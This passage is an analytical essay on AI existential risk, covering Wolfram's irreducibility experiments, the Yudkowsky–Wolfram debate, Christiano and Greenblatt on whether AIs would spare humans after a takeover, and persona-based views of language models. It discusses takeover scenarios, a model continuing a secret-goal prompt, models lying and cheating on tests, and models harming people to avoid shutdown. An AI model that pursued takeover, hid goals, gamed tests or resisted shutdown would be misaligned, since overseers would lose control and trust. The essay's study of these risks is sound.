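Many switches bring no improvement, but occasionally one produces a jump, and the procedure reaches 50 easily. Different random choices lead to different arrangements. In a similar task with other rules and a target of 30 steps, one run tried 1,705 switches, of which 780 contributed to the final array.

A person could solve the 50-step problem by hand, using Rule 4 everywhere except for a single Rule 146 in the black cell's column at the step when the cell is due to die. Rule 4 keeps the black cell in place until then. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white, and its neighbours stay white under Rule 4, so no black cells remain. Random switching normally doesn't find this solution. Most of the arrays it does find produce a complicated pattern that dies out at the right step, but no one can explain why, and Wolfram says they just "happen to work". He compares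 machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the wall has its particular pattern because those stones were available.

The training method partly determines how readable the result is. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the switch that helped most, he got an orderly, mechanical solution to the lifetime problem. But the same method got stuck when he tried to train an array to compute a numerical function, which random switching had achieved in 50,000 attempts.

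### What the arrays do outside the test

One reader commented under Wolfram's essay that its findings were a bad sign for alignment. The forum post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* makes a fuller case, arguing that if developers wander through possible algorithms until they find one that does what they want, they will get something roughly aligned with people, but with "wild edge cases" that could kill us.

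Wolfram's experiments give a small example of what happens in such cases. For the numerical function, every training input was a row with exactly one black cell, whose position stood for x. The position of the black cell in the last row stood for the answer, 0 or 1. Wolfram then ran the trained array on all possible starting rows, including those with many black cells. The most common result was an entirely white row, which doesn't encode an answer. The next most common were the correct codes for 0 and 1, followed by a row that gave both answers at once. He found no simple pattern in which starting rows led to which result. He thought adding noisy examples to the training would probably make the array much more reliable. Moving the coin in a few levels had a similar effect on the CoinRun agent.

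Outside its training, this array mostly broke down or gave one of the answers it had learned, and nothing it did looked like pursuing a different aim.

A system can be reliable even if we can't understand its workings. Wolfram trained arrays to compute functions of three black-or-white inputs. These inputs have only eight possible combinations, and the score counted mistakes on all of them, so an array with a perfect score is always right, however untidy it looks. Testing can't give the same assurance about a language model, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. This would be true even if the model's workings were tidy.

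In another experiment, a small version of the kind of network behind language models learned to continue a sine wave, and did so plausibly far beyond its training data. When Wolfram gave it a more complicated curve, it failed, and separate training runs produced different continuations. How a system behaves outside the test seems to depend on whether a simple pattern fits the examples. If none does, the behaviour seems to depend a good deal on chance. This agrees with the evidence that networks favour simple functions.

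None of these systems has a goal, as the array built by hand shows. If the black cell starts two places further to the left, the pattern never comes near the Rule 146, so it lives for as long as the array lasts. A system that steered towards a lifetime of 50 would find another way to make the pattern die, just as Yudkowsky's friend would find another route to the airport. The array has a selected objective but no learned one. Experiments like these therefore can't show which goals training tends to produce, or how often those goals include people.

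If a system has goals but the score doesn't determine whether it cares about people, it could still turn out to care. Premise 3 therefore depends on how likely training is to produce goals that leave people out. Irreducibility may explain why nobody can tell from the weights whether a system cares about people, but it doesn't make indifference more or less likely.

It could make indifference harder to catch, though. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training has an even chance of producing an indifferent system, and that developers would detect and correct 80 per cent of these. The probability that they end up with an indifferent system is then

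0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1,

or 10 per cent. If unreadable weights meant that they could correct only 20 per cent, it would rise to 40 per cent. This is a reason to be more worried about what developers will release. It doesn't change what current methods produce by default, since detecting and correcting indifference would be a special, successful effort.

It is also unclear how irreducible today's models are. In his 2023 essay on AI and the future of work, Wolfram wrote that a network through which data passes only once can't show irreducibility. ChatGPT also feeds its own text back into itself, but he thought its computation was almost always "quite shallow". A year later he concluded that training uses processes we can expect to be irreducible, even on very simple problems. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because data also passes through a rule array only once. The later statement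 may fit current models better than it fitted ChatGPT in 2023, because current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Living beside AIs as people live beside nature

Wolfram himself is much calmer about what irreducible AIs would be like. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he argues from his Principle of Computational Equivalence that the weather performs computations as sophisticated as those of a human mind, but there is no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to it. He told Edge, in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, that people get their notions of purpose from the particulars of their history. In 2023, he described what people care about as only a "thin sliver" of all possible computation. According to TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, he expects civilisations of AIs to exist alongside ours, much as the natural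 world does.

In this picture, AIs would be indifferent to human welfare, but that would not be disastrous. The weather is indifferent too, and people cope by forecasting what they can and building roofs. Wolfram expects AIs to surprise us as well, perhaps with their own equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. He thinks the best we can do is build our civilisation so that such things don't fundamentally matter to it.

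The obvious reply is that the weather doesn't steer towards a goal. Suppose one house in a street of 1,000 has no lightning conductor and a broken lock. Lightning that strikes a house at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting that one, but a burglar who tries every door will find it. People can protect themselves against storms because a storm doesn't look for the weak point in a defence. A capable system would look for it if the defence blocked its goal.

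Some natural processes get past our defences without any intention. Bacteria have become resistant to one antibiotic after another because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the rest to multiply. Humanity's long record of living alongside nature also partly reflects survivorship bias, since more than 99 per cent of the species that have ever existed are extinct.

Wolfram concedes that nature could wipe us out, and that we have had billions of years to adapt to nature but none to adapt to AIs. He also thinks AIs may inherit a human "drive to win", perhaps against people, which would make them quite unlike the weather. He hopes a constitution for AIs could restrain this drive until many of them reached some kind of balance.

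He expects a balance because some other system could always do better, but this is a claim about all possible machines. For any limit we set on running time, some Turing machine will run past it and still eventually stop. To dominate, an AI would only need to be stronger than the rivals that existed at the time, just as one company can be a hundred times the size of all its competitors even though there is no largest whole number.

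The comparison with weather fits a randomly chosen program better than it fits the systems companies build. Most programs don't recognisably pursue a goal, but developers train agents to finish tasks despite obstacles and give higher scores to the agents that do this well.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky argues that as a system becomes more capable than we are, we get worse at predicting its individual actions but can be more confident about where those actions will lead. He calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to write about characters more intelligent than their author. If Yudkowsky is right, we might be able to predict a disaster even if we can't predict each step an irreducible system will take.

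His usual example is chess. Suppose that a club player faces a strong engine, and that we could guess each of the engine's moves with a probability of one in three. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be

(1/3)<sup>40</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>−20</sup>,

which is less than one in ten billion billion. The result is much easier to predict. Under the rating system that chess players use, someone rated d points above an opponent should score on average

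1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For an engine rated 1,000 points higher, this comes to 0.997, so it will almost certainly win.

The engine's calculations may well be irreducible, but its victory is a pocket of reducibility. We can predict that it will win because it looks ahead along many lines of play and avoids the ones that don't lead to a win. Nothing in Rule 30 selects for a particular colour in the centre column, so we can't predict the column in the same way.

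This kind of prediction works only if the engine has a stable goal and we know what it is. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. If we know that an engine is superb at both games but not which one it is playing, we can expect it to win, but we can't say whether it will finish with plenty of pieces or with none. And if it switched at random between the two goals every few moves, we could infer very little from its skill about how the game would end.

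For AI, we can write the probability of disaster as

the sum, over all possible goals, of P(goal) × P(disaster, given that goal).

Vingean uncertainty helps us estimate the second factor, but not the first, which is the probability of each goal. Given a goal and enough ability, the system will probably achieve that goal, whether or not we can guess how.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what an AI's goal would be. He uses instrumental convergence to argue that the second factor is high for almost every goal. Similarly, someone watching an unfamiliar chess engine can expect it to protect its queen, whatever opening it prefers. But they have to know that it isn't playing losing chess, where the aim is to lose all of one's pieces. Anyone who forecasts disaster likewise has to assume that the AI's goal neither includes people nor can be achieved with few resources, and neither irreducibility nor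 Vingean uncertainty supports that assumption.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules are fixed and known to both players, and engines have beaten people in thousands of recorded games. We have no such record of a superintelligence acting in the world, so we can only argue about whether it would win.

The objection that nothing can be predicted is therefore too strong. It would also count against Wolfram's own prediction that people will live alongside AIs as they do alongside nature.

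### The 2024 debate

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed all this for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024, in the episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. According to its published summary, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence because alignment is hard and AI could develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the kind of goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. According to the episode's list of topics, they reached irreducibility within seven minutes and turned to optimisation goals and the risk to human existence just after the three-hour mark.

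Wolfram and Yudkowsky seem to have spent much of the time before that on definitions. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, reports that Wolfram asked what "wanting" means and whether the word treats a machine as human. The two made progress once they talked about steering towards outcomes instead. Wolfram also suggested that an AI might understand physics in a way that was quite alien to ours but equally valid. The listener thought this made no difference, since we can still use our own terms to describe events and ask whether people would survive them.

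By the same account, Wolfram worked out for himself how accidents of training could leave a system with a goal that nobody intended, and asked whether an arbitrary goal would be lethal on average. He doubted it. He compared the possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some place in its environment. But an advanced AI, unlike a mollusc, might be able to remake its environment to suit its goal. The average may also be the wrong measure, because a single system with a lethal goal would be enough to cause a catastrophe if it were far more capable than everything else.

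Yudkowsky argues that most goals become dangerous when a system optimises hard enough for them. The listener still did not understand afterwards why a system that set out to copy a strawberry cell by cell would also destroy the planet. A commenter suggested that the task might need decades of technical progress, which a nuclear war could interrupt, so the system's safest plan would be to take over the world. The listener replied that disabling all the nuclear weapons would take less effort. The commenter answered that people would repair them or build new ones, and that the power to prevent this for decades would amount to the power to rule the world.

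Like Bostrom's argument about the 32 paperclips, this applies only to a system that keeps trying to make success more certain. The listener asked what principle would make anything useful "go that hard", and no one in the discussion gave one.

The debate ended without agreement. Commenters recall Wolfram saying he understood Yudkowsky's point better and could be convinced, but couldn't think it all through on the spot. The listener remembers him asking for firmer estimates because he didn't share Yudkowsky's intuitions. One commenter called this a partial concession. Another complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility although Yudkowsky's argument probably didn't depend on it. New Savanna's blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) gives a kinder assessment, that the two had begun to understand each other by the fourth hour.

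In its announcement of the episode, MIRI (2025) mentioned that Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of asteroid risk if an asteroid were heading straight for the Earth. This comparison assumes much of what Wolfram was disputing. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years in advance because its motion is reducible. The closest equivalent for an AI would be knowing its goal.

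### What an AI cannot foresee

Irreducibility limits AIs as well as the people who build them. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram writes that there is no way to shortcut an irreducible process, "with AI or otherwise". In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he adds that a larger mind couldn't overcome this limit, but it might use more pockets of reducibility and so have a more precise model of the world.

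Irreducibility gives people some protection against plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. An AI couldn't calculate in advance how every government and company would react to what it did over the next ten years. It might have to experiment, which takes time and could reveal its plans. It might also be unable to verify that a more capable successor would share its goals, for much the same reasons that we can't verify an AI's goals. The AI might therefore hesitate to build one.

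The protection is limited, because an AI competing with people would need only to foresee more than they do. Steering also takes much less foresight than planning everything in advance. Take the chaotic process that keeps replacing x with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 3/4, it stays there. If it is off by a small amount e, the next value is

4(3/4 + e)(1/4 − e) = 3/4 − 2e − 4e²,

so the error roughly doubles at each step. An error of 0.001 makes the value impossible to predict after about ten steps. Now suppose that a controller measures x at every step, to within 0.001, and nudges it back towards 3/4. Each nudge leaves an error of at most 0.001, which grows to about 0.002 before the next nudge reduces it again. The controller can keep x close to 3/4 for ever, although without the nudges it couldn't say where x would be ten steps later. It does have to keep watching and be able to intervene,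 so an AI without access to the world couldn't do the same.

Limited foresight might give an AI a reason to seek control. Wolfram observes that modern life is predictable largely because of how people have built and controlled their surroundings. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes a hypothetical extreme optimiser that tries to put every atom on the most predictable path it can. People are hard to predict, so a system that gave their welfare no weight might find it easier to get rid of them than to forecast what they would do. But a system that couldn't foresee the results of such a drastic step might prefer to leave a tolerable situation alone.

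Irreducibility can also lead to harm when an AI isn't indifferent. An AI that gave human welfare great weight might still approve a drug whose worst effects nobody could have predicted. Wolfram raises a related problem with AIs that simply follow a constitution. People might regard a bad outcome as a bug and want to correct it, but the AI would have no way to see it as one. Once patients began to fall ill, an AI that valued human welfare as an end would have a reason to withdraw the drug, while an indifferent AI would withdraw it only if their illness interfered with another of its goals.

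## Whether a little concern would be enough

An AI that cared a lot about human welfare would at least have a reason to correct its mistakes. Premise 5 is about an AI that cares only slightly, so that w in G + w × H is positive but tiny. Soares's reasons why an AI would kill everyone, such as the energy in living things, apply only to an AI that gives people no weight. He said so in the 2023 discussion under *But why would the AI kill us*, where Christiano argued that even a very small weight could change the outcome.

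### What sparing people would cost

Christiano guessed that sparing people would reduce a powerful system's resources by only between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of that loss would come from delay, since keeping the Earth liveable might set back the system's industrial growth by about a month. Delay reduces the resources it can eventually reach because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of range, but this happens over billions of years, so a month makes very little difference.

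To see how much concern would be enough, scale G so that it is 1 if the system uses everything for its other goals, and H so that it is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. Let c be the fraction of its resources that sparing people costs. The system's total score is

1 if it kills people, and (1 − c) + w if it spares them,

so it spares them whenever w is greater than c. On Christiano's figures, c is at most a billionth. A system with a w of one in a million would still spare people if the cost were several hundred times higher than that.

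The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. Christiano used the trillionth to show how little concern would be enough. People together spend far more than $100 a year on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around.

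The same arithmetic applies to a slight dislike of people. A system with a w of minus one in a million would kill them even if it gained no resources. Christiano acknowledged this, and said the crux was whether an AI would have a small preference about humanity in either direction. His argument about resources shows that such a preference would probably determine whether people survived, but not whether the AI would want them to.

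### Where a little concern could come from

Christiano expects small preferences about people because he thinks that minds acquire their preferences in a messy way. Suppose a system ends up with 1,000 unrelated small preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of favouring human survival. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

If preferences against human survival are equally common, the chance of at least one is also 63 per cent, so messiness alone doesn't favour people. Christiano's other evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, do care a little about weaker creatures, although evolution was not directed at producing this concern.

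Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently. Evolution selected for descendants, and kindness happened to go with having them. A very different mind might develop in ways that people wouldn't recognise as niceness, or have a kind of niceness that power corrupts. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from such details. If many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, there are probably many routes to kindness, and another process might follow different ones. Humans are only one example, so they can't settle how common kindness is, but they do make it hard to justify near-certainty that an AI would have none.

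In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would spare us if it cared "by a very tiny fraction", but he thinks that getting it to care slightly is as hard as getting it to care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, since somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers could get a small amount of concern by doing a small part of the work. It is less effective against Christiano, who expects concern to arise without anyone designing it, as kindness did in humans.

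Others might also give the AI a reason to spare people. It could keep people, or scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens who would pay for them. More speculatively, a civilisation that had solved alignment could simulate AIs that believed they had just defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. Suppose an AI gives probability p to being in such a simulation, the reward is worth a fraction r of everything it could otherwise have, and sparing people would use up a fraction c. It gains by sparing them when p × r is greater than c. If r is one in a thousand and c is one in a billion, p only has to be slightly above one in a million. Another idea is that an agent should cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. Christiano thinks such arguments are strong when so little is at stake for the AI. Soares finds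 the sale of brain scans to aliens plausible, but says the idea of cooperating with distant agents has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it. All of these reasons depend on the AI taking remote possibilities seriously, and the payments also require someone who would rather buy human survival than anything else.

### When protecting people becomes expensive

Slight concern is enough only while an AI would give up very little by protecting people. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a war between AI systems, and in a war an AI would have to give up much more. Suppose two systems are fighting over everything, and a month's delay to protect people would lower one side's chance of winning from 50 to 49 per cent. For that system, c is 0.01, which is ten million times a billionth.

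Impatience has a similar effect. If a system values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it gets by about 0.4 per cent, which is four million times a billionth. But such a system would also have less reason to take over, especially if that took years, and more reason to accept a quick deal with people.

Christiano also lists cases in which the resources needed to keep the Earth liveable are not the main consideration. A fairly weak AI might make threats to get people to back down, and then carry them out. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might not like humans very much.

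Competition could also weaken slight concern over time, if the AIs that waste the least build the most successors. But if a lineage spends a billionth of its resources on people and falls behind its rivals by a billionth in every generation as a result, it will be only 0.1 per cent smaller than they are after a million generations. Competition would remove concern much faster if protecting people meant giving up something important, such as a lead in a war.

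### How likely people are to die after a takeover

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts rough probabilities on these possibilities. It assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone would reward them. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. One of his reasons is that the AIs might never get round to it, since human organisations are bad at tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial growth is then

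0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.7.

After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15 per cent. Adding deaths during the takeover itself, and the chance that the AIs actively want people dead, brings the probability of extinction to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

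0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half.

The result depends heavily on the first figure. A commenter under the notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of even slight concern, including the outside reasons, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter argued that there would probably be no takeover if developers had instilled concern for actual people well, and that if they had done it badly, the AI might be content with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 per cent reduces the result from 0.7 to 0.12.

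In the 2023 discussion with Soares, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone. He soon said the first figure felt closer to a third, and later edited his comment to lower it further. Christiano gave a single estimate there and did not revise it.

| Estimate, given an AI takeover | Outcome | Probability or share |
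|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | about 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023, original | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023, original | Everyone dies | about 33% |
| Greenblatt, as later edited | More than half of people die | 40% |
| Greenblatt, as later edited | More than 99% of people die | 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone dies | about 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Expected share of people who die | about 50% |

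The 2025 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Greenblatt now counts as dead anyone whom the AIs alter without consent in a way the person would consider as bad as death. All of these numbers are guesses, as he and Christiano say of their own. A later response to the 2025 notes puts the expected death toll at about 89 per cent, partly because an AI might not measure its losses in galaxies at all, and might turn against people after a discovery overturned its understanding of the world, even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

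### Concern of the right kind

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from the kind of concern an AI would have, rather than the amount. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that an AI acquires a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one of millions or billions of preferences, and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. They still expect this to go badly, because the preference could mean many different things and the AI's other preferences would distort it. In the notation above, H would be wrong even though w was large enough.

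This draws on Yudkowsky's argument, in a 2009 essay, that human value is fragile. He imagined a mind with almost every human value but no desire to avoid repetition. It would work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks the result would be almost worthless, even though the mind had nearly all of our values.

If the value of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would leave 90 per cent of it. Yudkowsky's claim is that for some parts it behaves more like a product,

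V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀,

where a single zero makes the whole thing zero. The AI's power matters too. Suppose it rates the best possible day at 100 and every other good day at 99. A weak system could do little about the difference, but a system that could arrange people's lives completely would replace all the other days with the best one.

A rough rule against repetition wouldn't be enough either. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky points out that people don't mind obeying the same laws of physics every day, but would mind playing the same level of a video game for ever. Slightly changing the level's colours each time wouldn't help, but an AI with a crude notion of novelty might make exactly that kind of change.

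The example shows how a single omission could ruin a future that an AI planned in every detail. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this future, since engineers skilled enough to instil everything except novelty could almost certainly have stopped the AI until they had finished. The argument is also weaker against an AI that leaves people a planet and doesn't interfere, because the people there would create their own variety. One commenter in the 2023 discussion expected AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect other beings' boundaries, which would give them a reason to leave existing people alone but not to create new ones. These AIs would still need some account of what counts as interference, but not a complete account of a good life.

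The fragility argument also applies to humans. If small differences in values are ruinous whenever someone powerful acts on them, then giving a human control of the universe would be disastrous if their values differed slightly from one's own. Some people may accept that, but then unchecked power is as much the problem as artificial minds are.

### Three ways for slight concern to go wrong

The supplement lists many ways an AI could care about people and still do them terrible harm. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

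In one case, the AI grants any wish that any person makes, within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity ends when someone wishes for it. If just one person in a billion would make that wish, the chance that at least one of eight billion people makes it is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.9997.

The rule is therefore lethal. But an AI that cared about people getting what they want would notice that granting this wish frustrates almost everyone else's. It would cause the disaster only if it cared about each wish separately, in the order they arrived, and ignored the rest. An AI could care in this way, but that would be odd, and the case gives no reason to expect it.

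In another of their cases, which is harder to dismiss, the AI wants to preserve humanity but edits people to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that parasites are eating alive. Christiano answers that ordinary kindness takes account of objections. If creatures hate the help they are getting, a kind person tries something else, and humans, unlike mosquitoes, can say that they don't want to be edited. Soares worries that people might agree to each small change and end up altered in ways they would have rejected at the start. Respect for people's objections would prevent the crude version of this case, but perhaps not this gradual one. Soares did concede to Christiano that, compared with an AI that killed people, one that kept and warped them had become somewhat more plausible to him.

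In a third case, the AI counts nearly all living things equally as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. A larger w would not help, because the AI would pursue the wrong goal more strongly. If it wanted as many happy creatures as possible, it would also have a reason to replace each human with the worms that the same resources could support. This case is the clearest example of the difference between a small w and a wrong H. How likely it is depends on whether an AI could learn in training to talk sensibly about people and still have such a strange idea of who they are.

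So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can't infer a good outcome just from an AI having some concern for us. But listing bad forms of concern doesn't show that they are more likely than good ones, for the same reason that counting possible goals couldn't establish premise 3.

### Survival, a decent life and the long-run future

Much of this dispute comes from the two sides answering different questions. Christiano's estimate is about whether people would die. In the same discussion, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he would count replacing us with an improved copy of humanity as killing us. He also said he could not confidently rule out humanity getting a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, but that this mattered little to him compared with what people could have made of the universe.

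Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if near-certain death is not the right prediction, announcing it is as wrong as climate activists saying that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that his post was only about a wholly indifferent AI. He added that he would count all but a few plausible futures after a takeover as death.

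How much concern would be enough depends on the outcome. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, and preserving the Earth probably less than a billionth. Keeping human bodies alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. An AI with very slight concern might therefore choose the shelter, where people would survive but might not have a decent life. If people wanted half of the reachable universe, c would be 0.5, and no slight concern would be enough.

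In another case from the supplement, an AI governs humanity for ever by the values of the 2020s, however much people come to resent them. Everyone might survive, and many might live comfortably, but people would have lost the power to improve their society. Premise 5 is doubtful if "save" means keeping people alive, but much stronger if it means leaving humanity in charge of its future. Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people shouldn't much affect what anyone does now, partly because people would lose power either way.

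The philosopher William MacAskill doubts an earlier step in the pessimists' forecast, the takeover itself. In a 2025 review of the book, he described current AIs as imperfectly rather than catastrophically misaligned, and suggested that a risk-averse AI could be misaligned and still safe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the trouble comes from new options rather than from imperfection as such. As AIs grow more capable, they find options that nobody anticipated, and goals that led to good behaviour among the old options may not do so among the new ones. He added that taking control may be the less risky choice for an AI, for instance if people might otherwise build a bolder rival. MacAskill responded that the risk of takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 per cent, and that he has put his own estimate at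 1 to 10 per cent.

Yet MacAskill is not optimistic about the long run. Posting as wdmacaskill, he separates the chance of avoiding extinction or a nearly worthless future from how good the future would be if we did avoid them, as a fraction of the best we could achieve. He uses a 20 per cent risk as an illustration, and argues that the second quantity is only 10 per cent or less. The expected value is then at most

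0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

of the best possible future. Removing the risk entirely would raise this to 0.10, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. He therefore expects people to lose most of what the future could hold even if alignment goes well and no AI ever takes control from them.

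## Whether learning from human text makes concern the default

Language models don't fit the assumption behind the argument for default indifference, which is that a machine starts without any concern for people and developers must add it. They first learn to continue text written by people, most of whom care about somebody, and developers train them to be assistants only afterwards. If this later training mainly picks out a helpful character that the model can already play, the model may have learned concern for people from the text.

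### A character from the text

Marks and colleagues develop this idea in detail. In one of their examples, a Claude model that has had only pre-training writes about David, who gives an ex-colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. They expect post-training to reuse this ability to keep track of what characters want, instead of building a new kind of agent. Evolution similarly turned one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A suitable character is also available, because developers reward chatbots for saying roughly what a helpful, knowledgeable person would say.

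We can therefore expect training that rewards any reply to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Training on plain statements about a character should have an effect too. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

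Studies of models' internal workings support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is stronger in badly behaved versions of the model and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning the pattern up or down makes bad behaviour more or less common. Lu and colleagues found that a model represents the Assistant much as it represents helpful human professionals, and that the scale on which it does so exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to recognise, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

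If they are right, premise 3 is based on the wrong set of goals. The goals that training could produce would mostly be those of characters in human writing, and most of those characters care at least a little about other people. Knowing what people value is different from valuing it, but a kind character does both.

The same writing also contains villains. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with words saying, in effect, that it must not reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this answer. The model apparently took the goal from stories about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave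 better.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another part of their book's supplement, that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one of them. An actor can play a nurse and then a murderer without being either, and watching the actor play the nurse tells us little about what the actor wants.

A human actor has plans apart from the role, but it isn't clear that a language model does. If it did, we might expect some sign of them when it isn't playing the Assistant. Usually it just continues the text, as it did before post-training. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

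One exception came from another test, in which the text described a coin toss that would decide whether the Assistant got a harmless puzzle or a request for help with mass poisoning. When asked to continue the user's words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome that led to the puzzle 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent. Before post-training, the same model had typically favoured neither side. The Assistant's preferences had spread to text meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues think this could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

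They also describe a way for a system to be indifferent even if all its characters are sincere. Suppose developers train a model to keep users talking, and it learns to switch to a different character whenever a user seems to lose interest. Each character might care about the user, but the switching would serve only to prolong the conversation. In the notation G + w × H, each character would have a positive w, but the system as a whole would have a w of zero and steer towards engagement.

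The persona selection model can explain away a lot of contrary evidence, which is a weakness. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and meaningless strings of characters can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to faults in the network's simulation of a human-like character. That is plausible, but if every unhuman behaviour counts as a fault in the simulation, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

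### Whether alignment is already happening

Adrià Garriga-Alonso draws a bolder conclusion in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He argues that models learn what is good and bad from pre-training, and that a little further training pushes them towards the good. He has seen much less cheating from reinforcement learning than older theories led him to expect. He also points out that people can read the models' reasoning, and says that nobody has caught one scheming to take over the world. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

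In one experiment he cites, a trading agent built on ChatGPT bought shares on inside information under pressure from its colleagues. The experimenters could bring the rate of insider trading close to 0 or 100 per cent by strongly discouraging or encouraging it in the instructions. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent was trying to do what its employers wanted. The result is good evidence of obedience but weak evidence of concern for the people insider trading hurts. His thesis is about "intent-alignment", meaning that models do what their developers intend. A system could be intent-aligned with a w of zero if its G were to carry out its developers' intentions. People might still be safe with such a system as long as its developers meant well.

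Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more cautious in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. A year earlier he had been getting nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied and cheated on tests. Anthropic now checks its models by having one AI try to draw another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in September 2025 than the models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. One serious fault, in which models harmed people to avoid being shut down, fell to "essentially 0" with a modest amount of extra training material. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, but Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the progress.

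Neither Leike nor Garriga-Alonso describes what would happen by default in the sense used here. Leike reports special efforts that succeeded. Garriga-Alonso's title is a forecast of what developers will produce. In a comment under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he gives much of the credit to Anthropic's researchers and says that if everyone working on alignment quit now, "we'd be in terrible shape". The line between default and special effort is blurred, though, since work that was special in 2023 may be a routine part of post-training by 2026.

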